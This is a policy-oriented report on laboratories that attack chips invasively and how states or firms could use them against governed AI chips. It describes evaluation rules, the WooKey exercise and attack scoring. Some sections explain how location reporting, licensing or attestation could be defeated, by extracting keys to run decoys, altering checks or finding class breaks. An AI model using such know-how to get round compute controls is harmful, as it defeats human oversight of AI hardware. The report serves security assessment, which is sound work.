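# Private and University Laboratories That Attack Chips Invasively, and Who Could Use Them Against Governed AI Chips

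## Invasive chip attacks and the AI chip controls they could defeat

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens a chip's package and makes physical contact with the circuits inside or alters them, usually to extract a secret key or disable a protection. Many laboratories do this work legally, including those run by bank-card testers, universities and firms that look for patent infringements. For thirty years their main targets have been smartcards (the self-contained computers in bank cards, phone SIMs and satellite-television cards) and other cheap security chips. AI processors may become targets too, because researchers and legislators have proposed controls that would let these processors report their location or would stop them from working without a licence. A state or wealthy company that wanted to escape those controls might seek help from the same laboratories.

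### Three classes of attack

Engineers sort physical attacks by how much they disturb the chip. Non-invasive attacks leave the package closed, and power analysis is the standard example. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different instructions, and in 1998 Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to recover the key from those differences. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), every smartcard then on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, and the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures.

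A semi-invasive attack exposes the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, but only reads or disturbs it with light or other radiation. In 2002 Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Sergei Skorobogatov mounted a photographic flashgun on a microscope and used it to make selected transistors conduct when they should not have. One such error in the right place can reveal a key or unlock a protected memory. Modern chips have so many layers of metal wiring that light from the front rarely reaches the transistors, so attackers now shine infrared lasers through the back of the chip, where the silicon is transparent to their light.

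An invasive attack makes physical contact with a chip's wiring. Anderson shows the result of one such attack on the ST16, a smartcard chip with a protective metal mesh over its surface. Analysts cut through the mesh and built a metal contact a few micrometres wide on top of it, so that a needle could reach a data line the mesh was meant to hide.

Skorobogatov (2011), in *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance*, compared three ways to extract the encryption key from the Actel ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military users. Each approach needed an initial study of between a week and a month. After that, invasive probing of the chip's wires took a day, a laser-induced fault took an hour, and power analysis took a day with cheap equipment or as little as ten minutes with commercial tools. He also gave a figure of a hundredth of a second for a new sensor technology, but this calls for more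 caution because he was promoting the technology in the talk. The invasive approach was the most expensive and was not the fastest, but Skorobogatov credited it with almost unlimited power to extract information from a chip. That power matters most when the chip's designers have already blocked the cheaper attacks.

### From package to circuit

Analysts first remove the package material around the die, chemically or mechanically, from the front or the back. If they want the chip to work afterwards, they must avoid breaking its connections.

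Then they photograph the circuit. An optical microscope is enough for old chips with features larger than about half a micrometre. For newer chips, they have to remove the layers one at a time (delayering) and use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which resolves structures too small to see with visible light. Delayering destroys the sample, so a laboratory needs spare chips.

The analysts reconstruct the circuit from the images. One person can trace a few thousand logic gates by hand; beyond that, image-processing software does most of the tracing. Anderson gave the going rate for reverse-engineering services in China as 30 cents a gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates, and he thought that skilled people had become scarcer than equipment. On a processor with billions of transistors, an attacker would hope to find and reconstruct only the small part that handles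 security.

Finding that part is a separate task. It might be the bus (the shared wires that carry data between processor and memory), a block of memory, a fuse that keeps the factory test mode locked, or a few gates that compare two numbers. On older chips, an analyst can pick out the main blocks by eye. By 2010, most security chips used layouts in which design software scatters the gates, so they look randomly placed across the die. Flash memory still stands out because its arrays are large.

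In the last step, the operator reads or alters the circuit. A probing station is a microscope with fine needles on micromanipulators, which the operator places on a wire to record or inject signals. On small modern circuits, the operator also needs a focused ion beam (FIB), a tool that cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. The FIB can cut a connection, join two others, or bring a buried signal up to a contact large enough for a needle. The industry calls this circuit edit. Operators can sometimes avoid contact by using optical probing, in which a laser microscope reads stored values through the back of a running chip.

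The instruments used in invasive attacks were developed for legitimate engineering work. When a product fails, the chipmaker looks for the cause by opening the chip, imaging it and measuring signals inside it. Engineers also use FIBs to rewire a prototype and test a correction before they pay to manufacture a new version. Because of these other uses, the tools are widely available. Probing stations are sold second-hand, and physics and materials laboratories own FIBs that, according to Anderson, outsiders can rent for about $100 an hour. An attacker would also need someone who knows where to cut the chip, which the rental price does not include.

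Cheap rental has also blurred an old classification of attackers. In 1991 IBM engineers divided them into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and assumed that only the last group would have the best tools. Anderson observed that clever outsiders now rent those tools, and that university teams and commercial competitors belong in the top class with national laboratories.

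### Governed AI chips

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with built-in mechanisms that report, limit or license its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main proposals, following a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Under offline licensing, the chip performs operations only if it holds a valid cryptographic licence. Usage metering produces trustworthy measurements of a chip's work, such as the amount of computation or the hours of operation. Location verification reports where the chip is. In the ping-based version, a server at a known location times the chip's reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K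 GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in.

O'Gara and colleagues note that firmware or driver updates could add some of these mechanisms to existing hardware. They also list protection against physical attack, potentially by states, among the open problems.

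Location reporting is the furthest along of these controls. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a software agent on the customer's servers that sends operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also provides attestation, which is cryptographic proof that the components are genuine and their configuration has not been altered. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. It has not said when the requirement takes effect.

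The US Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this general kind. In early December 2026 it was close to passage but not yet law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that the last of the lawmakers whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, whose final text Congress had not yet released.

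The version that Huizenga offered in June, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. Periodic inspections, a trusted company's sworn count of its chips, or location pings could qualify. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that involves physical changes to the hardware. Within two years, however, the department would have to assess stronger methods and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale. That estimate would help show how much protection such controls could provide.

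Other measures operate outside the chip. Two other bills joined the Chip Security Act in the defence package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also lists an interim Commerce rule of 16 November against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres overseas. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, intends to propose mandatory licensing on the chip itself next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

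Invasive laboratories matter when a control depends on a key or a check inside the chip, as attestation normally does and offline licensing would. If the control is a program on a server, an attacker can target the program without invasive tools such as an ion beam.

### One chip or every chip

An attacker might use a laboratory for three purposes. The first is to learn the chip's design, which may ruin several samples but only has to be done once. The second is to extract a secret, such as the key a chip uses to sign its reports. The third is to change the circuit so that a check always succeeds or a counter stops counting.

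Which of these helps an attacker depends on the control. If each chip signs its location reports with its own key, an attacker who extracts that key can run a decoy in an approved country while the real chip works elsewhere. But the chip has to survive the extraction. Anderson points out that reading keys by stripping a chip layer by layer has limited value where every device holds a different one, and here it would destroy the processor whose location the attacker wanted to hide. If a chip instead checks licences against the manufacturer's public key, it contains nothing that would let an attacker forge new ones. The attacker has to alter the check or study the design to find a flaw.

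The flaw is more valuable because it may lead to a class break, an attack that is developed on one sample but works on every device of that type at little extra cost. Television pirates relied on class breaks. Many subscriber cards shared one secret key, so extracting it once let pirates make any number of counterfeits, whereas a thief who broke a bank card could steal only from that one account. The mistake persisted in later chips. Skorobogatov reported that the latest generation of Actel's chips all shared the same secret factory key.

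O'Gara and colleagues put the hardware for training a leading AI system at more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. If each needed a day of invasive work, the time Skorobogatov gave for a much simpler chip, the job would take about 270 years at one workbench and nearly three years at a hundred. Every processor would also have to work afterwards. With a class break, the laboratory would not have to repeat the invasive work on every processor. It might spend a year and a large budget on a few samples and produce software that could defeat the same control on other chips of the same design.

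Giving each chip a unique key is the obvious defence, but a class break is still possible because all the chips share a design. Recovering from one would also be hard. A television company could post new cards to its subscribers, but an AI chipmaker with a flaw in its silicon could hardly replace a hundred thousand processors, especially those held by smugglers.

### The laboratories and the evidence about them

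Five kinds of private or university laboratory have some or all of the necessary skills. Smartcard evaluation facilities attack chips under licence so that a certification body can judge the chips' security. University groups break chips for research and publish their methods. Teardown firms open commercial products to analyse their design, often for clients who suspect patent infringement. Contract failure-analysis firms hire out instruments and operators to companies that need to find a defect. Security consultancies test products for their makers, and some also sell attack equipment.

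Public evidence about these laboratories varies in quality. Accreditation documents and test rules establish what a licensed laboratory must be able to do, but not how well it would do against a particular chip. Published experiments are the best evidence of what is possible because they name the target and usually the tools and the time taken. However, they tend to report successes and to involve chips older and simpler than an AI processor. Company records show which machines and services are for sale, but are written to attract customers. Court files can identify who paid whom for an attack, though only in cases that reached court. Cost models extend these findings to AI chips, but their estimates depend heavily on guesses about staff, time and spoiled samples. When a successful experiment contradicts a chip's certificate, the experiment settles whether the attack is possible, and the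 certificate records only what one laboratory tried before the chip went on sale.

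## What accreditation documents show about European smartcard laboratories

European governments license the laboratories that attack smartcards for certification, and many of the licensing rules are public. A chipmaker that wants to supply chips for passports or bank cards often needs a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A certification body reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue the certificate. The European rules call such a laboratory an IT Security Evaluation Facility, or ITSEF.

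The Common Criteria grade this search for weaknesses from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A chip that passes at the top level should resist attackers with "high attack potential", so a successful attack would require a great deal of time, skill, inside knowledge or equipment.

### Who licenses, pays and checks the laboratories

Until recently each country ran its own scheme, in which a national agency licensed the laboratories. Governments that had joined the SOG-IS agreement recognised one another's certificates. In France, the certification centre of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, audited laboratories and licensed each one for either software or hardware, according to *Inter-CESTI* (ANSSI, Amossys and colleagues, 2020). In Spain, the certification body is the Centro Criptológico Nacional, which is part of the national intelligence service.

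The European Union has now replaced these arrangements with a common scheme, the EUCC, established by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The regulation has applied since 27 February 2025. National schemes for the same products ended then, but certifications already under way had another year to finish.

A laboratory needs accreditation to work under the EUCC. For products at AVA_VAN.3 and above, it also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. The laboratory must show that it can judge a product's resistance to attackers with "significant skills and resources", and officials must interview its staff and review at least one pilot evaluation. The authorisation names the product categories it covers and expires no later than the accreditation. If the laboratory stops meeting the conditions, the authority must withdraw the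 authorisation.

The company that wants the certificate normally pays for the evaluation. Rycombe Consulting says that under the older British scheme, the sponsor of an evaluation paid for the work of both the laboratory and the certifier.

The sponsor may also be the product's developer, as the company MK Smart is in a Spanish report on an electronic travel document. This gives a laboratory a commercial reason to keep chipmakers satisfied, although the certification body makes the final decision if the laboratory and the developer disagree about how hard an attack is. Eurosmart (2023), an industry association, complained that the draft EUCC rules did not settle who would pay for the laboratories' extra monitoring work.

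The certification body also has to check that the laboratory's report fits the evidence and that the laboratory's staff applied the prescribed methods. Bodies that certify at the higher assurance level must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. If the assessment covers smartcards, the assessors visit the laboratory and question its evaluators about specific attack methods. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has to publish the resulting reports with sensitive details removed. These reports should become the best official evidence about individual laboratories, because the assessors examine people and equipment as well as paperwork.

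Some governments see much more of the laboratories' work than the public does. When a certification body tells the national authority about a flaw in a certified product, the European Commission's rules forbid it to include details of how to exploit the flaw, though the authority keeps its powers to investigate. In Spain, however, the certification body is part of the intelligence service, and it reviews laboratory reports as part of its job. A government in that position already has a good idea of what its laboratories can do, but it would still have to persuade or compel one of them to attack a chip for a purpose other than certification.

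An attacker might want the laboratories' files as much as their tools. An applicant must hand over all the information needed for the evaluation, including source code where necessary. The laboratory must keep its records securely for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. An outsider attacking the same chip would have to reconstruct much of that information from the silicon.

### What a laboratory must have

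ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) sets out what a smartcard laboratory needs. ENISA adapted it from an earlier SOG-IS document and still listed the 2023 version as applicable after updating several related documents in December 2025. The document lists nine categories of equipment for evaluating a new chip. The list is shorter for a composite evaluation, in which the laboratory tests software added to a chip that already has a certificate.

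| Equipment category | Examples | On the composite list? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment control | Control of voltage, clock and temperature | Yes |
| Chemical and mechanical | Tools for preparing samples | Yes |
| Imaging | Cameras, microscopes, SEM | Yes, but without the SEM as an example |
| Physical manipulation | Probing station, FIB | No |
| Design analysis | Software for studying a chip's layout | No |
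| Protocol analysis | Devices that intercept communications | Yes |
| Logical testing | Interface tests, vulnerability scanners | Yes |
| Side-channel analysis | Probes, oscilloscopes, analysis software | Yes |
| Perturbation | Pulse generators, lasers | Yes |

A laboratory must have unlimited access to the tools it needs for these attacks and must own most of them, so it may lease or share a few expensive machines. A licence therefore does not prove that a particular laboratory owns a FIB, even though the introduction to the requirements refers to capabilities that a laboratory must have "in its premises".

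Evaluators must be able to run standard and specialised equipment themselves, but they may rely on trained operators for "bespoke" equipment, the rarest and most expensive class. ENISA expects the evaluator to understand the machine well enough to direct the operator, who may be used to a different kind of work. For example, an engineer who normally uses a FIB to repair prototypes might not expect to be asked to expose a protected signal.

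This division of labour matters to anyone assembling an attack team, because the person who plans the attack and the person who runs the ion beam can be different people and may not need to share an employer. The planner has the broader job. ENISA requires evaluators to understand transistor physics, the layout of memory and logic, and the process that turns a circuit description into a physical chip. They must know how to open packages and remove metal layers, and have experience of failure analysis. They must also be able to adapt known attacks to the chip in front of them and, at least in principle, devise new ones.

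The requirements are much less specific about performance. The equipment list does not specify a minimum resolution for a microscope or FIB, the number of machines, or the generation of chip that the tools must handle. ENISA asks only that the tools be flexible enough for evaluators to customise their attacks. Two laboratories could satisfy that rule with equipment of very different quality.

### Three months of testing

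ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) gives only about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5, once the laboratory has analysed possible vulnerabilities. A composite evaluation should take one to three person-months. A laboratory can depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body.

Those three months must cover everything from software interfaces to power analysis and physical probing, so only part of the time goes to invasive work. The estimate has barely changed as the technology has developed. Common Criteria (2013) already gave a figure of about three person-months, and the version that ENISA finalized on 16 December 2025 gives the same one.

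Evaluators need not carry out an attack in full to estimate that it would take more than four months, if they have measurements that support the extrapolation. ENISA considers it unreasonable to expect a laboratory to spend extra time on attacks, and notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one product.

A state could spend far more time attacking a chip than an evaluator does. Ten people working for a year would contribute 120 person-months, forty times the guideline for evaluating a new chip. They would probably lack some of the help that manufacturers give evaluators, and extra labour does not guarantee a result. Even so, an evaluation that finds no practical attack in three person-months gives limited assurance against such a team.

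### The laboratories on the public record

Certificates identify some of the main laboratories. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) names SGS Brightsight as evaluator of an NXP operating system on a secure element, a small chip designed to protect keys. The certificate, dated 19 August 2025, is at AVA_VAN.5. In Germany, TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT) evaluated a smartcard application at the same level for a certificate issued in January 2023, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. Applus Laboratories evaluated the travel document in the Spanish report.

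All three products appear to be mostly software running on a chip. If the laboratories tested them as composite products, they would not have needed a FIB. The certificates show that the laboratories do high-level smartcard evaluations, but they are weak evidence of invasive skill. A certificate for a new chip that named the laboratory as the hardware evaluator would be stronger evidence.

France has a larger group of licensed laboratories. In 2019, ten held licences for CSPN, a national scheme with a lighter evaluation than the Common Criteria: Amossys, EDSI, CEA-Leti, Lexfo, Oppida, Quarkslab, Serma, Synacktiv, Thales and Trusted Labs. Only some also had Common Criteria licences. The ten included software as well as hardware specialists, so they can't all be counted as smartcard laboratories with invasive equipment.

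Official records contain much less information about the companies themselves. ENISA has to publish certificates, certification reports and lists of accredited and authorised laboratories, but the European Commission's list of required publications does not include owners, staff numbers or inventories of machines. Official records therefore cannot be used to count Europe's trained evaluators or FIBs, or to compare SGS Brightsight with TÜViT, CEA-Leti, Serma or Thales by size. Those figures would have to come from company accounts and the laboratories' own descriptions, where they exist.

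Laboratories can also change owners. For example, Keysight, an American maker of test instruments, has bought the Dutch security laboratory Riscure. A sale could change which government has legal power over a laboratory and who can direct its staff, even if the staff and equipment stay the same.

Brightsight can both evaluate products and issue certificates under SESIP, a separate scheme for connected devices, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Brightsight thumbs up to provide IoT security certification*. The company presents this as a convenience for customers. It also means that the degree of outside review behind a certificate may differ between schemes.

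### The WooKey exercise

In 2019 ANSSI gave all ten CSPN laboratories the same device to attack, a USB storage device called WooKey. It encrypts its owner's files and is unlocked with a smartcard and two PINs. ANSSI had developed WooKey and made its software and hardware designs public. Each laboratory received an open unit for experiments and a locked one that resembled the finished product.

ANSSI wanted to know whether the laboratories could handle products whose security depends on both software and hardware. It deliberately gave software specialists mostly hardware tests and hardware specialists more software tests. The laboratories worked independently and in parallel, and *Inter-CESTI* describes 15 of the attack paths they examined.

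One attack exploited a weakness in WooKey's cryptographic design to guess the first PIN. An automated rig tried four combinations a minute and found the four-digit PIN in 15 hours; trying every possibility would have taken about 41 hours. Another team sent random requests to the device's operating system and found a flaw that let an ordinary program switch off the barriers between programs. A third attack extracted encrypted keys through a side channel, which is information that leaks through a chip's power use or radiation.

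The evaluators' methods differed most on the bootloader, the program that runs first and checks that the device's main software is genuine and up to date. Some used fault injection, disturbing the chip with voltage or electromagnetic pulses to try to make the bootloader skip a check. Others analysed the code mathematically to find places where an error would help an attacker. Fault injection might also threaten a check for a valid licence on an AI chip.

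One team used equipment costing about €230 to cause many errors in the WooKey's bootloader, but the bootloader's safeguards prevented it from unlocking the protected memory. The team then attacked the smartcard-reading software, which lacked those safeguards. It combined an electrical fault with a programming mistake in that software and took control of the program about once an hour, at five attempts a second. The team demonstrated the final step on a development board with similar code, so this was not a complete attack on a finished WooKey.

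Other tests had little or no success. Random inputs reached 70 per cent of the smartcard communication code but exposed no flaw. In four days, evaluators with no special expertise in radio interception detected signals from the cable to WooKey's screen but did not recover a PIN from them. Including these results makes the exercise more useful than a list of successful attacks, although the article covers only the work its authors considered most relevant.

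ANSSI and the laboratories concluded that all ten could carry out software, hardware and combined attacks beyond their specialities. This conclusion calls for some caution because ANSSI designed the device, ran the exercise and licensed the participants, who also helped write the article. The results are arranged by attack, so they do not rank the laboratories. Still, the published methods and measurements support the narrower claim that these teams could find serious flaws in an unfamiliar device when they had its full design.

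The exercise provides almost no evidence about invasive attacks. ANSSI excluded FIBs, laser faults and the stripping of chips because they demanded more than a CSPN evaluation should consider. It also told the laboratories to treat the certified chip inside WooKey's smartcard as secure and examine only the application running on it, so the test left out the part of the device most like a smartcard laboratory's usual target.

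### From smartcards to AI processors

A smartcard authorisation does not automatically extend to AI processors. The EUCC allows certification at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 when a product fits an approved security profile or belongs to one of two technical domains: smartcards and similar devices, or hardware devices with security boxes. Any other product needs an exception from the national authority, which must approve the test method. A complete AI processor does not clearly belong to either domain.

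The part of an AI processor that protects its keys is a more likely candidate. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* lists 99 certificates, including one for a Nuvoton trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys and helps a computer prove which software it has started. A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), would apply the smartcard methods to both separate security components and those built into larger chips, and it covers components that serve as trust anchors in critical IT systems. If an AI chipmaker used such a component to protect licensing or attestation keys, it could hire a European smartcard laboratory to attack the component.

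The laboratory's staff would know how to look for exposed keys, weak sensors and checks that a fault could bypass, and the manufacturer could give them the design. Under the draft standard, the test method would be the same whether the component was separate or part of a larger chip.

The physical work could be much harder on current AI processors, which come from manufacturing generations that the industry labels 5 nm or 3 nm and have very small transistors beneath many layers of wiring. A laboratory can satisfy ENISA's requirements with a microscope and FIB suited to ordinary smartcards, because the rules set no performance threshold for newer chips. Its licence is good evidence that it has at least basic invasive competence on smartcards. Judging whether it could extract a key from a 3 nm processor and leave the processor working would require the specifications of its machines or, better,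 results from a comparable chip.

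## How laboratories share attack methods and score their difficulty

If two laboratories attack the same chip and reach different verdicts, chipmakers have a reason to hire the more lenient one. The European smartcard industry tries to prevent this by giving laboratories the same list of attacks to consider and points system for rating them. Both come largely from an expert group called the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, the documents in which the SOG-IS countries agreed how to apply the Common Criteria.

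### From ISCI to JHAS

The work began in the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI). Alain Merle, who was technical manager of the evaluation laboratory at CEA-Leti in France, described ISCI in his talk *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* as an informal group of chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. By the time of the talk, the group had come under JIL's management and become JHAS, but it had not yet adapted its rules to version 3 of the Common Criteria.

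*Achievement and good practices from ISCI* (Guerin, 2013) describes the later structure. ISCI, an initiative of the industry association Eurosmart, had two working groups, one for evaluation methods and one, JHAS, for attacks. Both were under a working group of the SOG-IS governments.

In a talk at CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, Tony Boswell, who worked for a British evaluation laboratory, explained why the industry needed such a group. The Common Criteria apply to every kind of IT product, so most of their requirements are generic. They did not ensure that different laboratories tested consistently, or that anyone tried attacks close to the state of the art. JHAS and its predecessors supplied the missing detail, which Boswell said took an unprecedented amount of collaboration.

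Eurosmart still operates JHAS. Its members are experts from certification bodies, laboratories, developers, users and other certification schemes, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS)*. Laurent di Russo of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics directs JHAS. Gordon Caffrey of NXP, another chipmaker, directs the group on methods, according to Eurosmart's *International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI WG-1)*. Both employers have a conflict of interest, because their chips are more likely to pass if attacks on them receive high difficulty scores. Certification bodies limit that conflict by taking part in JHAS and making the final decision in each evaluation.

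### What the group publishes and withholds

The scoring method is public. ENISA adapted it from the SOG-IS document for use under the EUCC. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), dated 8 December, added version 2 to the list of applicable documents, so the warning in the February 2025 draft that the Commission had not adopted it is out of date. Version 2 applies to certifications started since the regulation took effect at the end of December, while those already under way can continue with the earlier version.

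Anyone can also read a general description of the main kinds of attack. According to its section on physical attacks, for example, an attacker might extract internal signals, force a signal to a chosen value or disconnect a security feature. ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for fuller descriptions and sample ratings.

Eurosmart defended this secrecy in its *Response to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the EU Cybersecurity* (May 2026), arguing that attack catalogues need protection because they contain highly sensitive information, including attack methods. A detailed catalogue could save criminals months of work, and many cards already in use cannot easily be fixed.

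Developers and laboratories also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, presented on behalf of JHAS, bases its sample ratings on theoretical designs, partly to protect the hardware developers. Guerin recommended that members of the sister group find ways to share confidence in evaluation results without sharing the results themselves, which could reveal a developer's or laboratory's expertise. Competitors would probably contribute less if everything they disclosed became public.

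The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the work. A chipmaker outside the group must design its defences without the full list of attacks, and an independent researcher cannot tell whether the list is current or the sample ratings are fair. Eurosmart itself asked for more consultation when ENISA uses temporary working groups, to avoid "overly closed or opaque processes", though it was not referring to JHAS.

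GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and software, has published some attack guidance, *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), which anyone may redistribute. But its group of attack experts works under a non-disclosure agreement and admits at most two people from each member company. The public catalogue therefore does not prove that these experts would be willing to publish everything they know.

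JHAS's secrecy probably hinders criminals more than governments. Government certification bodies take part in the group, and Spain's is part of an intelligence service. Guerin's talk includes a list of contributors to the sister group, which links to the website of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. A state whose agencies certify chips may already have access to the catalogue. Other states might obtain it from one of the many companies and laboratories that take part.

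### How the points work

When evaluators find an attack that works, they score its difficulty in points, and harder attacks score higher. At AVA_VAN.5, the chip fails if any attack they find scores below 31. If the easiest one scores 31 or more, the chip can pass even though the evaluators know a way to break it.

ENISA divides each attack into two phases, identification and exploitation. Identification is the work of developing the attack and demonstrating it for the first time, and it produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another chip of the same type. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the script. They estimate points for each phase and add them together.

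The general Common Criteria method does not score discovering an attack separately from repeating it. Smartcard users wanted separate scores because an attack that takes a year to discover may take only an afternoon to repeat once someone posts the instructions online.

| Factor | Levels, from easiest to hardest | Identification points | Exploitation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour, under a day, under a week, under a month, over a month, over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
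| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical, critical+ | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
| Samples needed | Under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None, standard, specialised, bespoke, multiple bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
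| Special test samples | Public or not needed, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | Not allowed |

A chip with a total below 16 gets no rating. Above that, the ratings are basic (16 to 20), enhanced-basic (21 to 24), moderate (25 to 30) and high (31 or more). If any factor is "not practical", meaning the attack would be of no use to an attacker, the rating is automatically high.

#### Time

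Most time bands are worth more points in exploitation than in identification. An attack gets 3 points if it takes three weeks to develop and another 6 if it takes three weeks to repeat.

Whether an attack is too slow to be practical depends on how the device is used. ENISA gives the example of a card whose individual key stops working within days of the owner reporting it lost. An attack that takes a week to extract that key is useless, but even a year of work could be worthwhile for a key shared by the whole system. Cancelling individual keys is a weaker protection for AI chips, because a company attacking its own processors would not report them missing. Someone else would have to notice and cancel the keys.

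#### Expertise

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings described in a manual. An expert can devise a new attack or adapt a complex one to a different chip. A FIB operator can count as an expert even when the attack is routine, because running the machine takes so much experience. The "multiple experts" level applies only when the attack needs expertise in clearly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

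#### Knowledge and special samples

Points for knowledge depend on how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. Other companies can get restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement. Only a few named individuals can see information rated critical+, such as a chip's full design database. That database may be readable only with the manufacturer's own software, and ENISA argues that stealing anything useful would take so long that the manufacturer would probably notice.

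When evaluators rate how secret this information is, they ignore that the laboratory and certification body have seen it. That is reasonable if both can be trusted, but it makes the score misleading if a government compels one of them to help. An attack that scored 6 points because it needed critical design information would be easier for someone who already had the laboratory's files.

The last factor covers special samples, which make testing much faster by letting a laboratory load test programs, turn off some protections or choose the secret key. Evaluators calculate one score for the attack as they performed it, including points for access to the special sample, and another for an attacker without one. They normally use the lower score.

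#### Samples

An attacker may need many chips because some break during preparation or because the attack works only occasionally. ENISA treats an attack as impractical if it would use up too large a share of the chips produced. For a product with 20,000 units, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. The limits rise with the number of units produced, up to a maximum of 2,000 and 500 for mass-produced chips.

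ENISA tells evaluators to consider the cost of samples, but the points depend on how many are used. Ruining either 20 bank cards or 20 AI processors would score 1 point in identification, although the processors would cost far more.

#### Equipment

ENISA rates equipment mainly by its purchase price, whether new or refurbished. Equipment priced up to €10,000 is standard, such as an ordinary computer or a simple rig for disturbing a chip's voltage. Equipment between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialised, such as probing stations and high-end laser workstations, and anything above €200,000 is bespoke.

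Evaluators rate low-end FIBs and scanning electron microscopes as specialised and high-end ones as bespoke, the upper two classes of equipment. They may lower a bespoke rating if an attacker could rent the machine, so the rental market can affect whether a chip passes.

#### Novelty

Until the certification bodies declare a new attack method mature, it earns points for the time and skill that went into inventing it. After that, the same attack on the same chip can score less, even if nobody has improved it. The SOG-IS document from which ENISA adapted its rules gave JHAS the job of harmonising the date on which a method counts as mature, whereas ENISA's version refers only to harmonisation under the EUCC.

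### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to extract a key from a security chip, and each chip has a different key. The team works from public information and has no special samples. Developing the attack takes more than a month (5 points) and requires experts in two fields (7), 10 to 29 chips (1) and a high-end FIB (5), for a total identification score of 18.

Repeating the attack on another chip takes between a week and a month (6 points), one expert (4) and the same class of machine (6). The second team needs fewer than ten samples, which adds no points. Exploitation therefore scores 16, which brings the total to 34, so this attack would not prevent the chip from passing at AVA_VAN.5.

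The result depends on how the evaluators classify the FIB. If they decided that a cheaper or rented machine would do and classified it as specialised, the attack would lose 2 points in each phase. The total would fall to 30, and the chip's rating would drop from high to moderate, even though the laboratory had done the same work and found the same weakness.

Schröder's examples show how much a chip's defences can affect an attack's score. He gave 23 points to an attack that used needles to read internal wires on a chip without countermeasures. One expert developed it in less than a month, and it required only specialised equipment. A protective mesh with its own sensors, or wiring laid out to hide the important signals, could have raised the score. Invasive attacks do not automatically score higher than attacks that leave the chip intact, such as power analysis. He gave one power-analysis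 attack 27 points, 4 of them for a special sample that the evaluators had used.

If all chips of the type in the worked example share one master key, the first team can put the key in its instructions, and nobody has to repeat the physical attack. Under ENISA's general rule, exploitation then scores zero, which leaves 18 points and a basic rating. Under another rule, an attack that uses bespoke equipment should be rated at least moderate. Even then the chip fails, because a moderate rating corresponds to AVA_VAN.4, not AVA_VAN.5, according to iTeh Standards' draft standard for smartcard platforms.

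A chip with a shared key would score poorly even if the attack were much harder. With public information and no special samples, identification can score at most 23, or 25 if the package is exceptionally difficult to remove. The total could reach 31 only if the attacker also needed secret design information or special samples, or if the attack was too slow or used too many chips to be practical. The scoring system therefore gives chipmakers a strong incentive to avoid the shared secrets that television pirates exploited.

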